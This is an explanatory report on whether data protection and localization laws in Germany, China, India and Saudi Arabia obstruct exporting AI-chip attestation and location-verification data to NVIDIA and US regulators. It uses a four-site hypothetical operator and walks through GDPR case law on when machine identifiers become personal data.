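# Data localization and data protection laws as obstacles to sending chip attestation abroad

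## What a chip attestation report contains and who receives it

In chip attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity and configuration that someone else can check. Cloud customers use it to confirm that a rented machine contains genuine hardware and runs unaltered firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. Attestation has recently gained a second use in checking the location of exported chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company NVIDIA, but smugglers have moved many of them to China. A signed statement from a GPU sold to a data center in Frankfurt could show an official in Washington that the chip is still there.

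Several kinds of law could restrict sending an attestation report out of the country where the chip is located. Data protection law limits what organizations may do with information about identifiable living people, including whether they may send it abroad. Data localization laws require companies to store certain data inside the country, and some also ban sending copies out. Blocking statutes forbid people in a country to comply with certain foreign laws or to give information to foreign authorities. Whether any of these laws stops an operator (the company that runs the data center or rents out the chips) from reporting on its GPUs depends largely on what the report contains and who receives it.

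### How a chip proves what it is

The company that made the chip, the vendor, prepares attestation at the factory. It puts a secret key into each chip, in a place where ordinary software cannot read it, and issues a certificate: a small signed file that ties the matching public key to that one chip. From then on a check goes like this:

1. The verifier, which is the party or software doing the checking, makes up a long random number and sends it to the chip. This is the challenge.
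2. The chip measures itself. The measurements are mostly hashes, short fingerprints that it computes from its firmware and settings. If anyone changes a single bit of the firmware, the fingerprint comes out completely different.
3. The chip signs the measurements and the random number together, using its secret key. The signed bundle is the evidence.
4. The verifier checks that the certificate leads back to the vendor, that the signature fits the certificate, and that the random number is the one it has just sent. That last check stops a cheat from replaying an old recording.
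5. The verifier compares the fingerprints with reference values, which the vendor publishes for each approved version of its firmware. If everything matches, the result is a pass. Otherwise it is a fail, often with a note on which component did not match.

This exchange does not involve the AI model on the chip or the customer's files. But the certificate identifies one particular chip for as long as the chip exists, so evidence from January is easy to link to evidence from June. Whoever runs the verifier sees the evidence, while everyone else may need to know only that the chip passed. An operator could in principle run the verifier in its own building.

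Officials like signed evidence because paperwork is easy to forge. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, US prosecutors this year accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of NVIDIA-powered servers to China. The alleged scheme used falsified paperwork and dummy server shells, and moved the real machines on after the inspections. A dummy shell cannot answer an attestation challenge because it has no key in it.

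### How signal delay gives a rough location

Attestation alone doesn't show where a chip is, because a genuine GPU can sign a valid report in Shenzhen or in Singapore. The usual remedy is to time the reply. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 150 × *t* kilometers from the landmark.

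If a landmark in Frankfurt gets a chip's reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometers. That circle includes Paris, London, Prague and Vienna, so the reply gives little information about the chip's street address. It does rule out Shanghai, which is about 8,800 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 59 milliseconds. Signals travel through glass fiber at roughly two thirds of the speed of light, and routers and signing add delay, so the true distance is shorter than the calculated one and the 750-kilometer limit still holds.

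A cheat can add delay to make a chip look farther from the landmark than it is, but cannot remove delay to make it look nearer. A fast reply is therefore good proof that the chip is near the landmark. A slow reply could come from a chip in China or from a nearby chip on a slow network, so it doesn't establish where the chip is. Operators near a border need a landmark close by, or the circle of possible locations will extend into the neighboring country. The method works only if the secret key stays in the chip, because someone who extracted it could sign from anywhere.

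The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared the available methods in *Location Verification for AI Chips* and judged delay-based schemes the most promising. It estimated that a software-only version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. NVIDIA has built similar software, which, according to Tom's Hardware, estimates where GPUs are running from network delays and telemetry, the measurements that machines send out continuously, such as power use, temperature and utilization.

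### What NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence collects

Fleet Intelligence carries out these checks. NVIDIA introduced it in 2025 to monitor the health of large GPU fleets and made it generally available in May 2026. An operator installs a small program, called an agent, on every GPU server, and the agent streams telemetry to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs (NVIDIA, 2026). Operators view their own fleet through a web portal. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, so anyone can inspect what it gathers. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the agent only reads data and changes nothing on the machine. It works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, with cryptographic attestation for the two newer generations.

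NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the fields the agent collects and gives a reason for each. The list includes 45 fields of machine metadata, which the agent collects once per machine or when something changes, and a long series of recurring measurements. The attestation evidence and the account details of the people who use the portal are also legally relevant, but they are not on the list.

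| Group | Typical contents | Example values from NVIDIA's list |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation evidence | the chip's certificate, its signed fingerprints, the challenge | not in the list |
| Machine metadata: network | host name, private IP address, public IP address, MAC address | host1; 10.10.10.128; 1.1.1.1; 02:8c:1c:00:01:04 |
| Machine metadata: hardware identity | GPU serial number, disk serial number, GPU model | 1234567890213; drive-ua-disk-3; NVIDIA A100-SXM4-40GB |
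| Machine metadata: state | time of last boot, operating system, driver version | 2025-07-21T23:19:09+02:00; Ubuntu 22.04.5 LTS; 535.154.05 |
| Measurements | power in watts, temperature, memory in use, utilization | units only |
| Account details | presumably names and work email addresses of the operator's staff | not in the list |

(An IP address is a machine's address on a network, private inside the building and public on the internet. A MAC address is the hardware address of a network card. The host name is whatever the operator has chosen to call the server.)

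None of the 45 metadata fields gives a country or a street address, but some still indicate a location. The public IP address usually points to a city or at least a country. The example boot time ends in "+02:00", an offset from universal time that in July fits Frankfurt but not Shanghai, Mumbai or Riyadh.

The measurements show how busy each GPU was, how much memory it used, and which kinds of arithmetic it did. NVIDIA notes that the energy counter helps in understanding "which workloads or tenants consume the most power over time". A tenant here is a customer who rents the machine. Someone with months of this data could make a decent guess at when a tenant was training a large model. Whether any of it counts as information about a person depends on who can connect a machine to a person.

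Most of the list has no bearing on smuggling. To establish that a GPU is genuine and near Frankfurt, a verifier needs the attestation evidence and the time the GPU takes to respond, not the hard disk's mount point or the memory temperature. The list includes those fields because Fleet Intelligence began as a maintenance tool, and maintenance engineers want as much data as possible.

### Who now demands the data

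Until this autumn, Fleet Intelligence was optional for operators. In November, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enroll to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. Tom's Hardware, relaying that report, noted that enrollment stayed voluntary for everyone else and that NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

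On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it will require cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in AI computing, known as neoclouds, to use the tool to verify which chips they have and where, for audits by the US Commerce Department. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool now covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs and that the requirement will apply to "some" overseas providers. NVIDIA also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery. It has not announced a start date or which chip generations the requirement covers. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that nobody knows what happens to a provider that refuses, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no enforcement procedure or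 penalties.

The press accounts also disagree on who verifies the chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, conducts an audit. Infobae reports that customers do so using the tool, while TechRadar reports that NVIDIA does. The difference matters legally because a German operator that answers BIS directly gives information to a foreign authority. If NVIDIA instead passes on what its cloud service already holds, the operator has sent data to a supplier, which then shared it with its own government.

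BIS's rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, and NVIDIA says it is applying the rule worldwide. According to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*, the rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center that serves countries barred from buying those chips, chiefly China. This closes a gap left by location checks, since a Chinese company can rent a GPU in Malaysia without the GPU ever moving. To comply, a seller has to find out who the data center's customers are, which location data cannot show. A list of customers is more sensitive, commercially and legally, than a list of chips.

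The broadest demand is in the Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in May 2025. It would direct the Commerce Department to require some means of detecting diversion for every advanced AI chip sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense package, the National Defense Authorization Act. Maggie Eastland reported the next day that Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the bill needed and that its text had changed only minimally. As of 4 December congressional leaders had not released the final package and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defense package every year for half a century, so the bill has a good chance of becoming law.

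What would the Act accept? The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) summarizes the committee version as "on-site audits, legal attestations, or location trackers". The most detailed recent wording comes from Representative Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, who offered it as an addition to the defense bill in June. It recognizes four methods:

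- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic statements by an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary, or another entity that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable, confirming that it can account for all the chips;
- "ping-based" checks, which are the timed challenges from a landmark server;
- any other mechanism that demonstrates "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

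The bill calls the company statements "attestations", which is confusing because a manager signs them and no chip is involved. "Sworn statements" is a better term, and press accounts of the bill also use it (*declaraciones juradas* in Infobae).

Inspections and sworn statements avoid the data problem because no machine has to send anything, but the operator does not get to choose the method. Under Huizenga's text, the Secretary may prescribe different methods for different regions and companies. Inspections and sworn statements are also easier to fool. Laiba Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a smuggler can tidy up before the auditor arrives. The Super Micro allegations suggest that this risk is more than theoretical. Infobae, drawing on MIT Technology Review,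 describes the ping option as the hardest to evade and cites a September finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that it is also the cheapest. So there will be pressure to use pings, which do send data.

The same June text would let the Secretary keep a record of every exported chip, with its location and current end user, and require anyone involved in selling, overseeing or physically guarding the chips to supply the information for it. For an operator abroad, this power may matter more than the choice of method, because even an inspection ends with someone sending a list to Washington.

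### Four sites and four reports

A hypothetical company can illustrate how foreign law affects attestation. The operator, which is not American, rents out GPUs from data centers in Frankfurt, Shanghai, Mumbai and Riyadh. Each site has 128 servers with eight GPUs each, or 1,024 GPUs per site and 4,096 in all. The Shanghai GPUs are H200s, the most advanced NVIDIA chips that the US government has allowed into China, and the operator bought them under a US license before NVIDIA stopped selling them there. Fleet Intelligence offers no attestation for H200s, which belong to the Hopper generation, but the example assumes that every GPU can sign evidence, so that the sites differ only in their law. NVIDIA is the vendor, its checking service (assumed to be in the United States) is the verifier, and BIS is the eventual reader.

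The operator could send any of four reports:

- Full telemetry is what Fleet Intelligence gathers today: the metadata of all 128 servers at a site and a continuous stream of measurements. If each GPU sent only thirty readings a minute, one site would export some 44 million readings a day.
- The inventory report is a signed list with one line per GPU, giving serial number, status and location. A line might read "1234567890213, verified, Frankfurt", and each site's list has 1,024 of them.
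- The aggregate report contains only totals: Germany 1,024 verified chips, China 1,024, India 1,024, Saudi Arabia 1,024.
- The zero-knowledge report is a cryptographic proof that a statement about the chips is true, which reveals nothing else about them. The statement could be that every GPU on the operator's export license answered a fresh challenge this month and stands in the country that the license names. BIS would learn that this is so without learning a single serial number.

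The American demands match these reports fairly well. NVIDIA's announcement calls for full telemetry, at least if neoclouds have to run the agent in its current form. A BIS audit, or the record of chips and end users in the June text, needs something like the inventory report. The sworn statement that a company can account for all its chips is close to a signed aggregate report. Nobody yet asks for a zero-knowledge report, though the Act's catch-all method would allow one if the Secretary found it convincing.

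### The argument that foreign law stands in the way

Spelled out, the claim that data laws block these reports needs four premises:

1. The report contains data that a law of the country covers.
2. Sending the report abroad, or giving it to its recipient, is an act that the law restricts.
3. No permission is available in practice. Most such laws have exceptions, contracts or approvals that allow a transfer, so these must be closed to the operator, or too slow or uncertain to use.
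4. The operator cannot cut the report down until the law no longer applies and still have a report that does its job.

The operator can lawfully send a report out of a country unless all four conditions hold for that report and that country. Four sites and four reports make sixteen cases, and there is no reason to expect the same answer in all of them.

Full telemetry very likely contains some data that the law covers, since it includes IP addresses and staff accounts. How much of it a report needs to include depends on the report's purpose. If BIS wants to know whether 1,024 GPUs are still in Germany, the operator can drop most of the 45 metadata fields. If it wants to find out which chip went missing and through whom, the report has to keep serial numbers and perhaps customers' names. People who disagree about whether data law is a real obstacle often disagree about what the report needs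 to show.

The objection comes mainly from two American industry groups, which make a looser version of it. TechNet, an association of technology companies, says many countries have strict laws on where companies may store and process data and who may access it. It argues that foreign governments could take remote verification to mean that Washington has "ongoing technical visibility" into systems on their soil. That perception could lead to new localization mandates or restrictions on American hardware, even if nobody touches user data. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) made a related argument in March, in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. He warned that Chinese vendors would advertise their chips as tracking-free. He also objected to a reference to "workload verification methods" in the version then before the committee, because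 reports to Washington on what customers compute would alarm friendly governments and companies. The June text does not contain that phrase.

Neither group names a current law that forbids an operator to send a chip report. TechNet predicts what governments may do next, and Flynn himself calls allies' worries about American technology unfounded. TechNet's forecast may well be right, since governments do write laws out of irritation, and one that dislikes the reports can change the answer to any of the four premises. But people who say that data sovereignty makes chip tracking impossible often confuse a forecast of new laws with an existing prohibition.

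The main reply comes from the CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* maintains that ping-based checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. It says that companies, not the government, would prove that their chips are where they should be. TechNet had objected that sites with no internet connection cannot answer pings, and the Fund replies that those sites could use audits instead. The design of a timed challenge supports much of this, since the chip's reply need not contain customer data or workload measurements. But the check isn't anonymous, because the landmark still sees an IP address and a certificate that belongs to one chip.

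The Action Fund also argues that location reporting is feasible because chips already transmit a huge amount of data about temperature and power consumption. That is true, but legal trouble is most likely to begin with that data. Defenders of chip tracking would do better to argue that a location check doesn't need it.

If a software check costs under $1 million, verification becomes a cheap substitute for blunter controls. IAPS argues in its paper that such checks could reduce the need for export bans on whole countries. That gives a government in Riyadh or Delhi an incentive to allow the reports, and TechNet's forecast leaves out this incentive.

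Whether chip tracking is feasible is less disputed than it was. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said people at NVIDIA told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that of course they could do it. Less than three weeks after that story, NVIDIA made its own tool compulsory for neoclouds.

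The drafters in Congress seem to have taken the legal objection seriously. Representative Huizenga's earlier draft of the bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), did not address foreign data law, but his June 2026 text does. A clause in it requires the Commerce Secretary, when proposing regulations, to explain how they can work in countries with data localization or data privacy laws, "providing flexibility if such laws require novel or flexible approaches". The clause names no country or law. If it survives into the final package, the Secretary will have 270 days from enactment to offer this explanation.

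## When data about a machine is personal data

The objection that foreign law blocks chip reports depends on the reports containing data that the law covers. In Frankfurt, the obvious candidate is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which applies only to personal data. A number that identifies a machine, such as a GPU's serial number, can be personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that the number a manufacturer gives a truck can be personal data for one company and not for another, and the same is true of much of what a GPU server sends out.

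### The definition

Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, personal data is "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The test for whether someone is identifiable, set out in Recital 26 of the regulation's preamble, takes into account all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them. The controller is the organization that decides why and how to process the data.

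"Information" in the definition of personal data covers nearly everything. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that it includes opinions as well as facts. A memory temperature is also information, so none of NVIDIA's fields falls outside the definition on this ground.

The "relating to" requirement excludes much more. Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person, and any one of these is enough. Suppose a log shows that server 41 restarted at 23:19. The content of that log is about a server. If a manager reads the restart times to check on the night technician, the purpose links the log to the technician. If the technician loses a bonus because of the log, its effect also links it to the technician.

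A "natural person" is a living human being. The operator is a company, and most of its tenants will be companies or universities, so much of the data about who owns and rents which GPU is not personal data.

A person is "identifiable" if someone can pick them out directly, by name, or indirectly, by combining the data with other information. Article 4(1) of the GDPR gives identification numbers, location data and online identifiers as examples. Location data here means a person's whereabouts, so the location of a GPU in a Frankfurt rack isn't location data in this sense.

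Data counts as indirectly identifying a person only if the identification relies on "means reasonably likely to be used", judged by factors such as cost, time and available technology. The CJEU disregards a means of identification if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labor that the risk of identification is insignificant. Without this limit, almost any number would be personal data, because somebody can usually connect it to a person.

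### IP addresses, truck numbers and a failed bank

Patrick Breyer, a German politician and privacy campaigner, sued the federal government because its websites logged each visitor's IP address along with the page, the search terms and the time. Breyer's address was dynamic, meaning that his internet provider gave him a new one for each connection, and only the provider knew which customer had it at a given moment. A German appeal court held that, unless Breyer had entered his name on the site, the address was not personal data in the government's hands.

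The CJEU took a wider view in *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016). It held that a dynamic IP address is personal data for a website operator that has legal means of identifying the visitor with the internet provider's help. The court accepted an indirect route. German law did not let the provider give the visitor's name directly to the operator, but after a cyberattack the operator could apparently go to the authorities, who could get the name from the provider and start criminal proceedings.

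A GPU server's public IP address differs from the website visitor's address in Breyer's case, since it normally belongs to the operator and nobody is browsing behind it. The case matters for chips because it concerned identifying a person indirectly, through information held by someone else. The June text of the Chip Security Act allows a record of chips and end users, which an official could use to trace a serial number to the tenant. It is uncertain whether a European court would take a foreign authority's powers into account, because the legal channels in Breyer's case were German.

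The case closest to a GPU serial number concerns the vehicle identification number (VIN), the unique code manufacturers give every vehicle. Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel, a German association of parts wholesalers, sued the Swedish truck maker Scania for better access to its repair data, and they disputed whether Scania had to supply a list of all its VINs. The regional court in Cologne, which thought a VIN was generally not personal data, asked the CJEU whether EU vehicle rules obliged Scania to disclose the numbers.

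In *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel eV v Scania CV AB* (2023), the CJEU held that a vehicle identification number (VIN) becomes personal data for anyone who reasonably has the means to link it to a specific person, though it is not personal data in itself. Those means exist for vehicles because the registration certificate lists the VIN with the name and address of the holder, who may be the owner or someone with only a legal right to use the vehicle. If the wholesalers could make the link, the VIN was personal data for them and, indirectly, for Scania, the manufacturer, even if Scania could not make the link itself. The VIN is not personal data for the manufacturer if the vehicle doesn't belong to an individual.

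No public register links GPU serial numbers to people, and companies own almost all data center GPUs. The closest equivalent to a vehicle registration certificate is the operator's customer database, which records who rents which machine. The CJEU's reasoning on vehicles also covered people who use one without owning it, so a tenant who rents a server in their own name is in much the same position as someone who leases a truck.

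In Scania, the court also found that EU vehicle rules obliged manufacturers to supply VINs, and that this legal obligation made the disclosure lawful. But under Article 6(3) of the GDPR, such an obligation must come from EU law or the law of a member state. The Chip Security Act is an American statute, so it could not provide that legal basis in Frankfurt.

In 2017 the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, wrote down Banco Popular's capital and had its shares transferred to Banco Santander. The Board later invited the former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with a random 33-digit code in place of each author's name. Only the Board could match the codes to people. Replacing names with codes and keeping the key is called pseudonymization. The European Data Protection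 Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for EU institutions, received five complaints that the Board had not told people Deloitte would receive their comments.

The CJEU rejected the EDPS's argument that data of this kind always stays personal because the key exists somewhere. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters in some other way, such as cross-checking against other sources. They remained personal data for the Board, which had the key. The Board also had to tell people about the recipients when it collected the comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify anybody. If coded data later reaches someone who can identify the people in it, it counts as personal data for that transfer and for whatever the new holder does with it.

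European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of privacy groups, reads the ruling differently. EDRi's *When data relate to us* argues that pseudonymized data is still personal data because somebody can re-identify it. That is true for whoever has the key, but as a general claim it is hard to reconcile with the ruling, in which the judges rejected treating such data as personal "in all cases and for every person".

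### A test for a field in a chip report

Put together, the judgments give a test that anyone can run on any field:

1. Does the field reveal anything about a human being, through its content, purpose or effect? If it concerns only a machine or a company, it is not personal data.
2. Who will have the field? Count the operator, the verifier, BIS and anyone to whom they pass it on.
3. Can any of them get from the field to a particular person, lawfully and without disproportionate effort?

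If the recipient can identify the person, the field is personal data for both the recipient and the operator. If only the operator can identify the person, the operator keeps its duties under the GDPR, but the field may not be personal data for the recipient. In the Frankfurt example, the operator would still have to tell an individual tenant that NVIDIA receives data about the server, even if NVIDIA sees only codes.

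The table applies this to the two detailed reports. "Traceable" means the field is personal data for anyone who can look up the tenant, which always includes the operator.

| Field | Report | Server rented by a company | Server rented by one individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU serial number, status, location | both | no | traceable |
| Attestation evidence | full telemetry | no | traceable |
| Disk serial numbers and other machine identifiers | full telemetry | no | traceable |
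| Private IP address, MAC address | full telemetry | no | traceable |
| Public IP address | full telemetry | no, it is the operator's | traceable |
| Host name | full telemetry | only if it contains or hints at a name | traceable, or worse if it contains a name |
| Time of last boot | full telemetry | rarely, if staff records reveal who restarted the machine | traceable |
| Operating system, driver, memory size | full telemetry | no | barely, since these describe the machine |
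| Power, temperature, utilization | full telemetry | no, unless one known person uses the server | traceable, and revealing |
| Point of contact, portal accounts | full telemetry | yes, for everyone | yes, for everyone |

For most servers, the inventory report contains no personal data. A line such as "1234567890213, verified, Frankfurt" describes a chip that one company owns and another rents. The signature doesn't add personal data either if the operator uses NVIDIA's own function. According to the release notes for NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, users can request a PDF of the inventory signed with an NVIDIA certificate. A sworn statement contains more personal data than such a PDF, even one that lists 1,024 GPUs, because a manager has to sign it.

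Full telemetry needs more care, mainly because people fill in some fields by hand. Factories and software generate nearly all of the 45 metadata fields, but an administrator chooses the host name and often the mount point (the folder path under which a disk appears) and the disk volume name. NVIDIA's examples for these fields are harmless, whereas in a real data center the host name might be "jweber-gpu-07" and the mount point "/home/jweber".

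### Names, single tenants and working hours

A host name that contains an employee's name is personal data for everyone who sees it, because identification takes no effort. This is true even in a business setting. In April 2025, in a Czech case, the CJEU held that the names, signatures and contact details of people who represent a company are personal data. Replacing the host name with a code can help, but an ordinary hash is a poor choice because anyone can hash a list of common surnames and compare the results. A random code, like those the Single Resolution Board used, avoids this problem as long as the list that matches codes to host names stays with the operator.

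The point of contact is just as clearly personal data. NVIDIA recently changed this label in its portal from "people in charge" to "point of contact", which may sound less personal but makes no legal difference. A named contact can also make other data personal. If the portal connects Julia Weber with a group of sixteen servers, a record of how often those servers fail is also a record of how well she looks after them. Listing a shared mailbox for the operations desk instead avoids both problems, unless only one person works there.

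Now suppose a doctoral student rents one server with eight GPUs and pays with her own credit card. The operator knows her name from the bill, so everything it records about the machine is personal data for the operator. Whether the data is also personal for NVIDIA depends on what NVIDIA can find out. If it receives only serial numbers and a contract bars it from asking for customers' names, the reasoning in the Deloitte case favors treating the data as non-personal for NVIDIA. But Fleet Intelligence also lets tenants set up their own alerts, and if she does so, NVIDIA probably has her email address. If BIS keeps a record of end users that includes her name, the eight lines for her GPUs in the inventory report are personal data for BIS. By the logic of the Scania case, they are then also personal data for the operator that sends them, regardless of what the operator itself knows.

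If her university rents the server instead, the tenant is an institution, and the operator may never learn that she exists. The university knows that she does, so the outcome depends on whether NVIDIA or BIS would realistically ask it.

Utilization traces are the most intrusive part of her data. A GPU that becomes busy at 9:10 every weekday and goes idle at 18:40 gives a fair picture of when she works, including her lunch breaks, sick days and holidays. A regular gap from Friday evening to Saturday evening might even hint at her religion, which the GDPR protects more strictly than working hours. A trace reveals more when she types commands and waits for answers than when she runs a three-week training job, which keeps the GPU busy while she sleeps. On a server that fifty people share, individual patterns are hard to tell apart.

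### What the Dutch government found in Microsoft's telemetry

The best-known precedent for treating diagnostic data as personal data comes from the Netherlands. In 2018 the Ministry of Justice and Security commissioned the consultancy Privacy Company to assess Microsoft Office, which civil servants used on some 300,000 computers. The assessors found that Office could send Microsoft between 23,000 and 25,000 types of event, and that 20 to 30 engineering teams worked with the data. One event recorded that a user had pressed backspace several times in a row, a sign that they were unsure of a spelling. When someone looked up a word in the online spelling checker, Microsoft could also receive the sentences around it.

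The assessors classed this stream as personal data because it carried identifiers that pointed to individual users and their devices. A year earlier, the Dutch data protection authority had reached a similar view of the telemetry in Windows 10. Neither finding is a court judgment, and the ministry acted as a customer rather than a regulator. In response to the ministry's assessment, Microsoft added settings that reduce the stream and agreed to stricter contract terms. A follow-up assessment in 2019 found that these changes had dealt with the high risks in the desktop version.

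Office telemetry is only partly comparable to GPU telemetry. Office runs on a computer used by one person who has logged in by name, so nearly every event is something that person did. A data center GPU usually works for an organization, and its memory heats up regardless of who is using it. The Dutch findings therefore apply directly to only two parts of full telemetry, the portal accounts of the operator's staff and the traces from single-user servers, and are weak precedent for the rest. They do refute the argument that data is harmless because engineers collect it only to fix faults, since Microsoft's engineers also wanted to fix faults.

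### The definitions in China, India and Saudi Arabia

The operator's other three sites come under newer laws with similar definitions. Article 4 of China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) covers all kinds of information relating to identified or identifiable natural persons, which is close to the European wording. It excludes anonymized information, meaning information that can no longer identify anyone and that nobody can restore. A recommended national standard on personal information security lists hardware serial numbers and MAC addresses among its examples of personal information, but the entry concerns devices that an individual commonly uses, such as a phone. GPU reports from a rack server in Shanghai hardly fit that description. The serious obstacles in China come from rules that don't depend on whether the data is personal.

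India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 defines personal data as any data about an individual who is identifiable by or in relation to it. "About" sounds narrower than the GDPR's "relating to", so an Indian lawyer might argue that a log of server restarts is about the server even when a manager uses it to check on staff.

Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) covers any data that may lead to identifying an individual, directly or indirectly, and lists license numbers and personal property among its examples. It also covers data about dead people if the data could identify them or a member of their family.

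None of these three definitions refers to the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. An operator in Riyadh therefore has less legal text than one in Frankfurt to support an argument that NVIDIA could identify a tenant only with great effort. The four laws agree on the clear cases. Julia Weber's name and email address are personal data at all four sites, and the serial number of a GPU that one company rents from another is not.

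### The EU's proposal to change the definition

The European definition may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. It would have added a paragraph to Article 4(1), under which information would no longer be personal data for everyone who holds it just because one organization can identify the person. European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* points out that a recipient's ability to identify someone would also not by itself make the data personal for the sender. That would undo the part of the Scania judgment that made VINs "indirectly" personal for the manufacturer.

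The member states did not accept this. A leaked draft, reported this year by IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, dropped the Commission's paragraph. The Council, which represents the national governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the position keeps the definition and adds an Article 25a on when pseudonymized data is personal. As the firm describes it, the same data may be personal for a controller and its processors, the companies that handle data on its behalf, but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way of identifying anyone.

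The privacy group noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, thinks this still narrows the definition. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports its warning that user IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR. Both descriptions can be true, because the wording of Article 4(1) would stay the same while a new article would govern how to apply it. How far the Council's text goes beyond the 2025 judgment will depend on details that may change in the negotiations. These cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by 24 November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than a thousand amendments tabled by members of the Parliament.

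The reform would change little for the Frankfurt operator, which can already identify its individual tenants and its own staff, so their data remains personal data for the operator under every version. It matters more for NVIDIA. If NVIDIA runs Fleet Intelligence on the operator's behalf, it is a processor, and under the Council's approach the student's utilization trace is personal data for NVIDIA as well. If NVIDIA collects the data for its own checks on where chips end up, it looks more like an independent recipient and could argue that the GDPR does not cover a coded trace. NVIDIA has strengthened the case that it is acting for itself by making the tool compulsory for audits.

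### Which fields have to go

Personal data is not forbidden data, and an operator can send it lawfully if it meets the GDPR's conditions. Removing it is simpler, though, and takes less than the length of NVIDIA's list suggests:

- The named point of contact and the staff's account details have to go from whatever BIS receives. A shared mailbox can replace the contact.
- Host names, mount points and volume names have to go, or the operator has to replace them with random codes and keep the key in Frankfurt.
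- For servers that one identifiable person uses, the recurring measurements have to go. So do the serial numbers and addresses, if the recipient could find out who that person is.

A verifier can check whether the GPUs are genuine and near Frankfurt almost as well without host names or contact details. The signed evidence contains no host name, and a timed challenge does not require contact details. A landmark server does see the IP address that a reply comes from, but the operator can route all replies through one gateway for the whole site. The detour only slightly enlarges the area where the GPUs could be.

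The third removal has greater drawbacks. Suppose individuals rent three of the 128 servers in Frankfurt. The operator can run the full agent on the other 125 and stop sending measurements for the 24 GPUs in the rented servers, which can still answer challenges. NVIDIA's engineers then cannot see a failing memory module on those machines, and the student may have to report the fault herself. If BIS could trace the serial numbers to her, the inventory would also have to omit those 24 GPUs or list them without serial numbers. The auditor would then have to accept the gap or send someone to Frankfurt to inspect the GPUs.

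Removing personal data causes the most trouble when officials need to know who uses the chips. The rule on remote access requires sellers to know a data center's customers. A customer list is personal data if it includes private individuals, but not if it names only companies. An official looking for a Chinese company that rents GPUs through a private person needs the names that the operator has removed.

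## Sending personal and machine data out of the European Union

Chapter V of the GDPR (Articles 44 to 50) allows the Frankfurt operator to send personal data abroad only by certain legal routes. Once the operator has removed personal details from the host names, these rules cover little more than staff contacts, some IP addresses and the traces of individual tenants. The rest is machine data. Other EU laws govern it, and none of them imposes a general export ban.

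### What counts as a transfer

The GDPR does not define "transfer". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, supplied a test. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023), a transfer takes place if three things are true:

1. A controller or processor (the exporter) is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question.
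2. The exporter sends personal data to another controller or processor (the importer), or makes the data available to it in some other way.
3. The importer is in a country outside the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

If any of these is missing, Chapter V does not apply, as JD Supra notes in its summary of the draft version.

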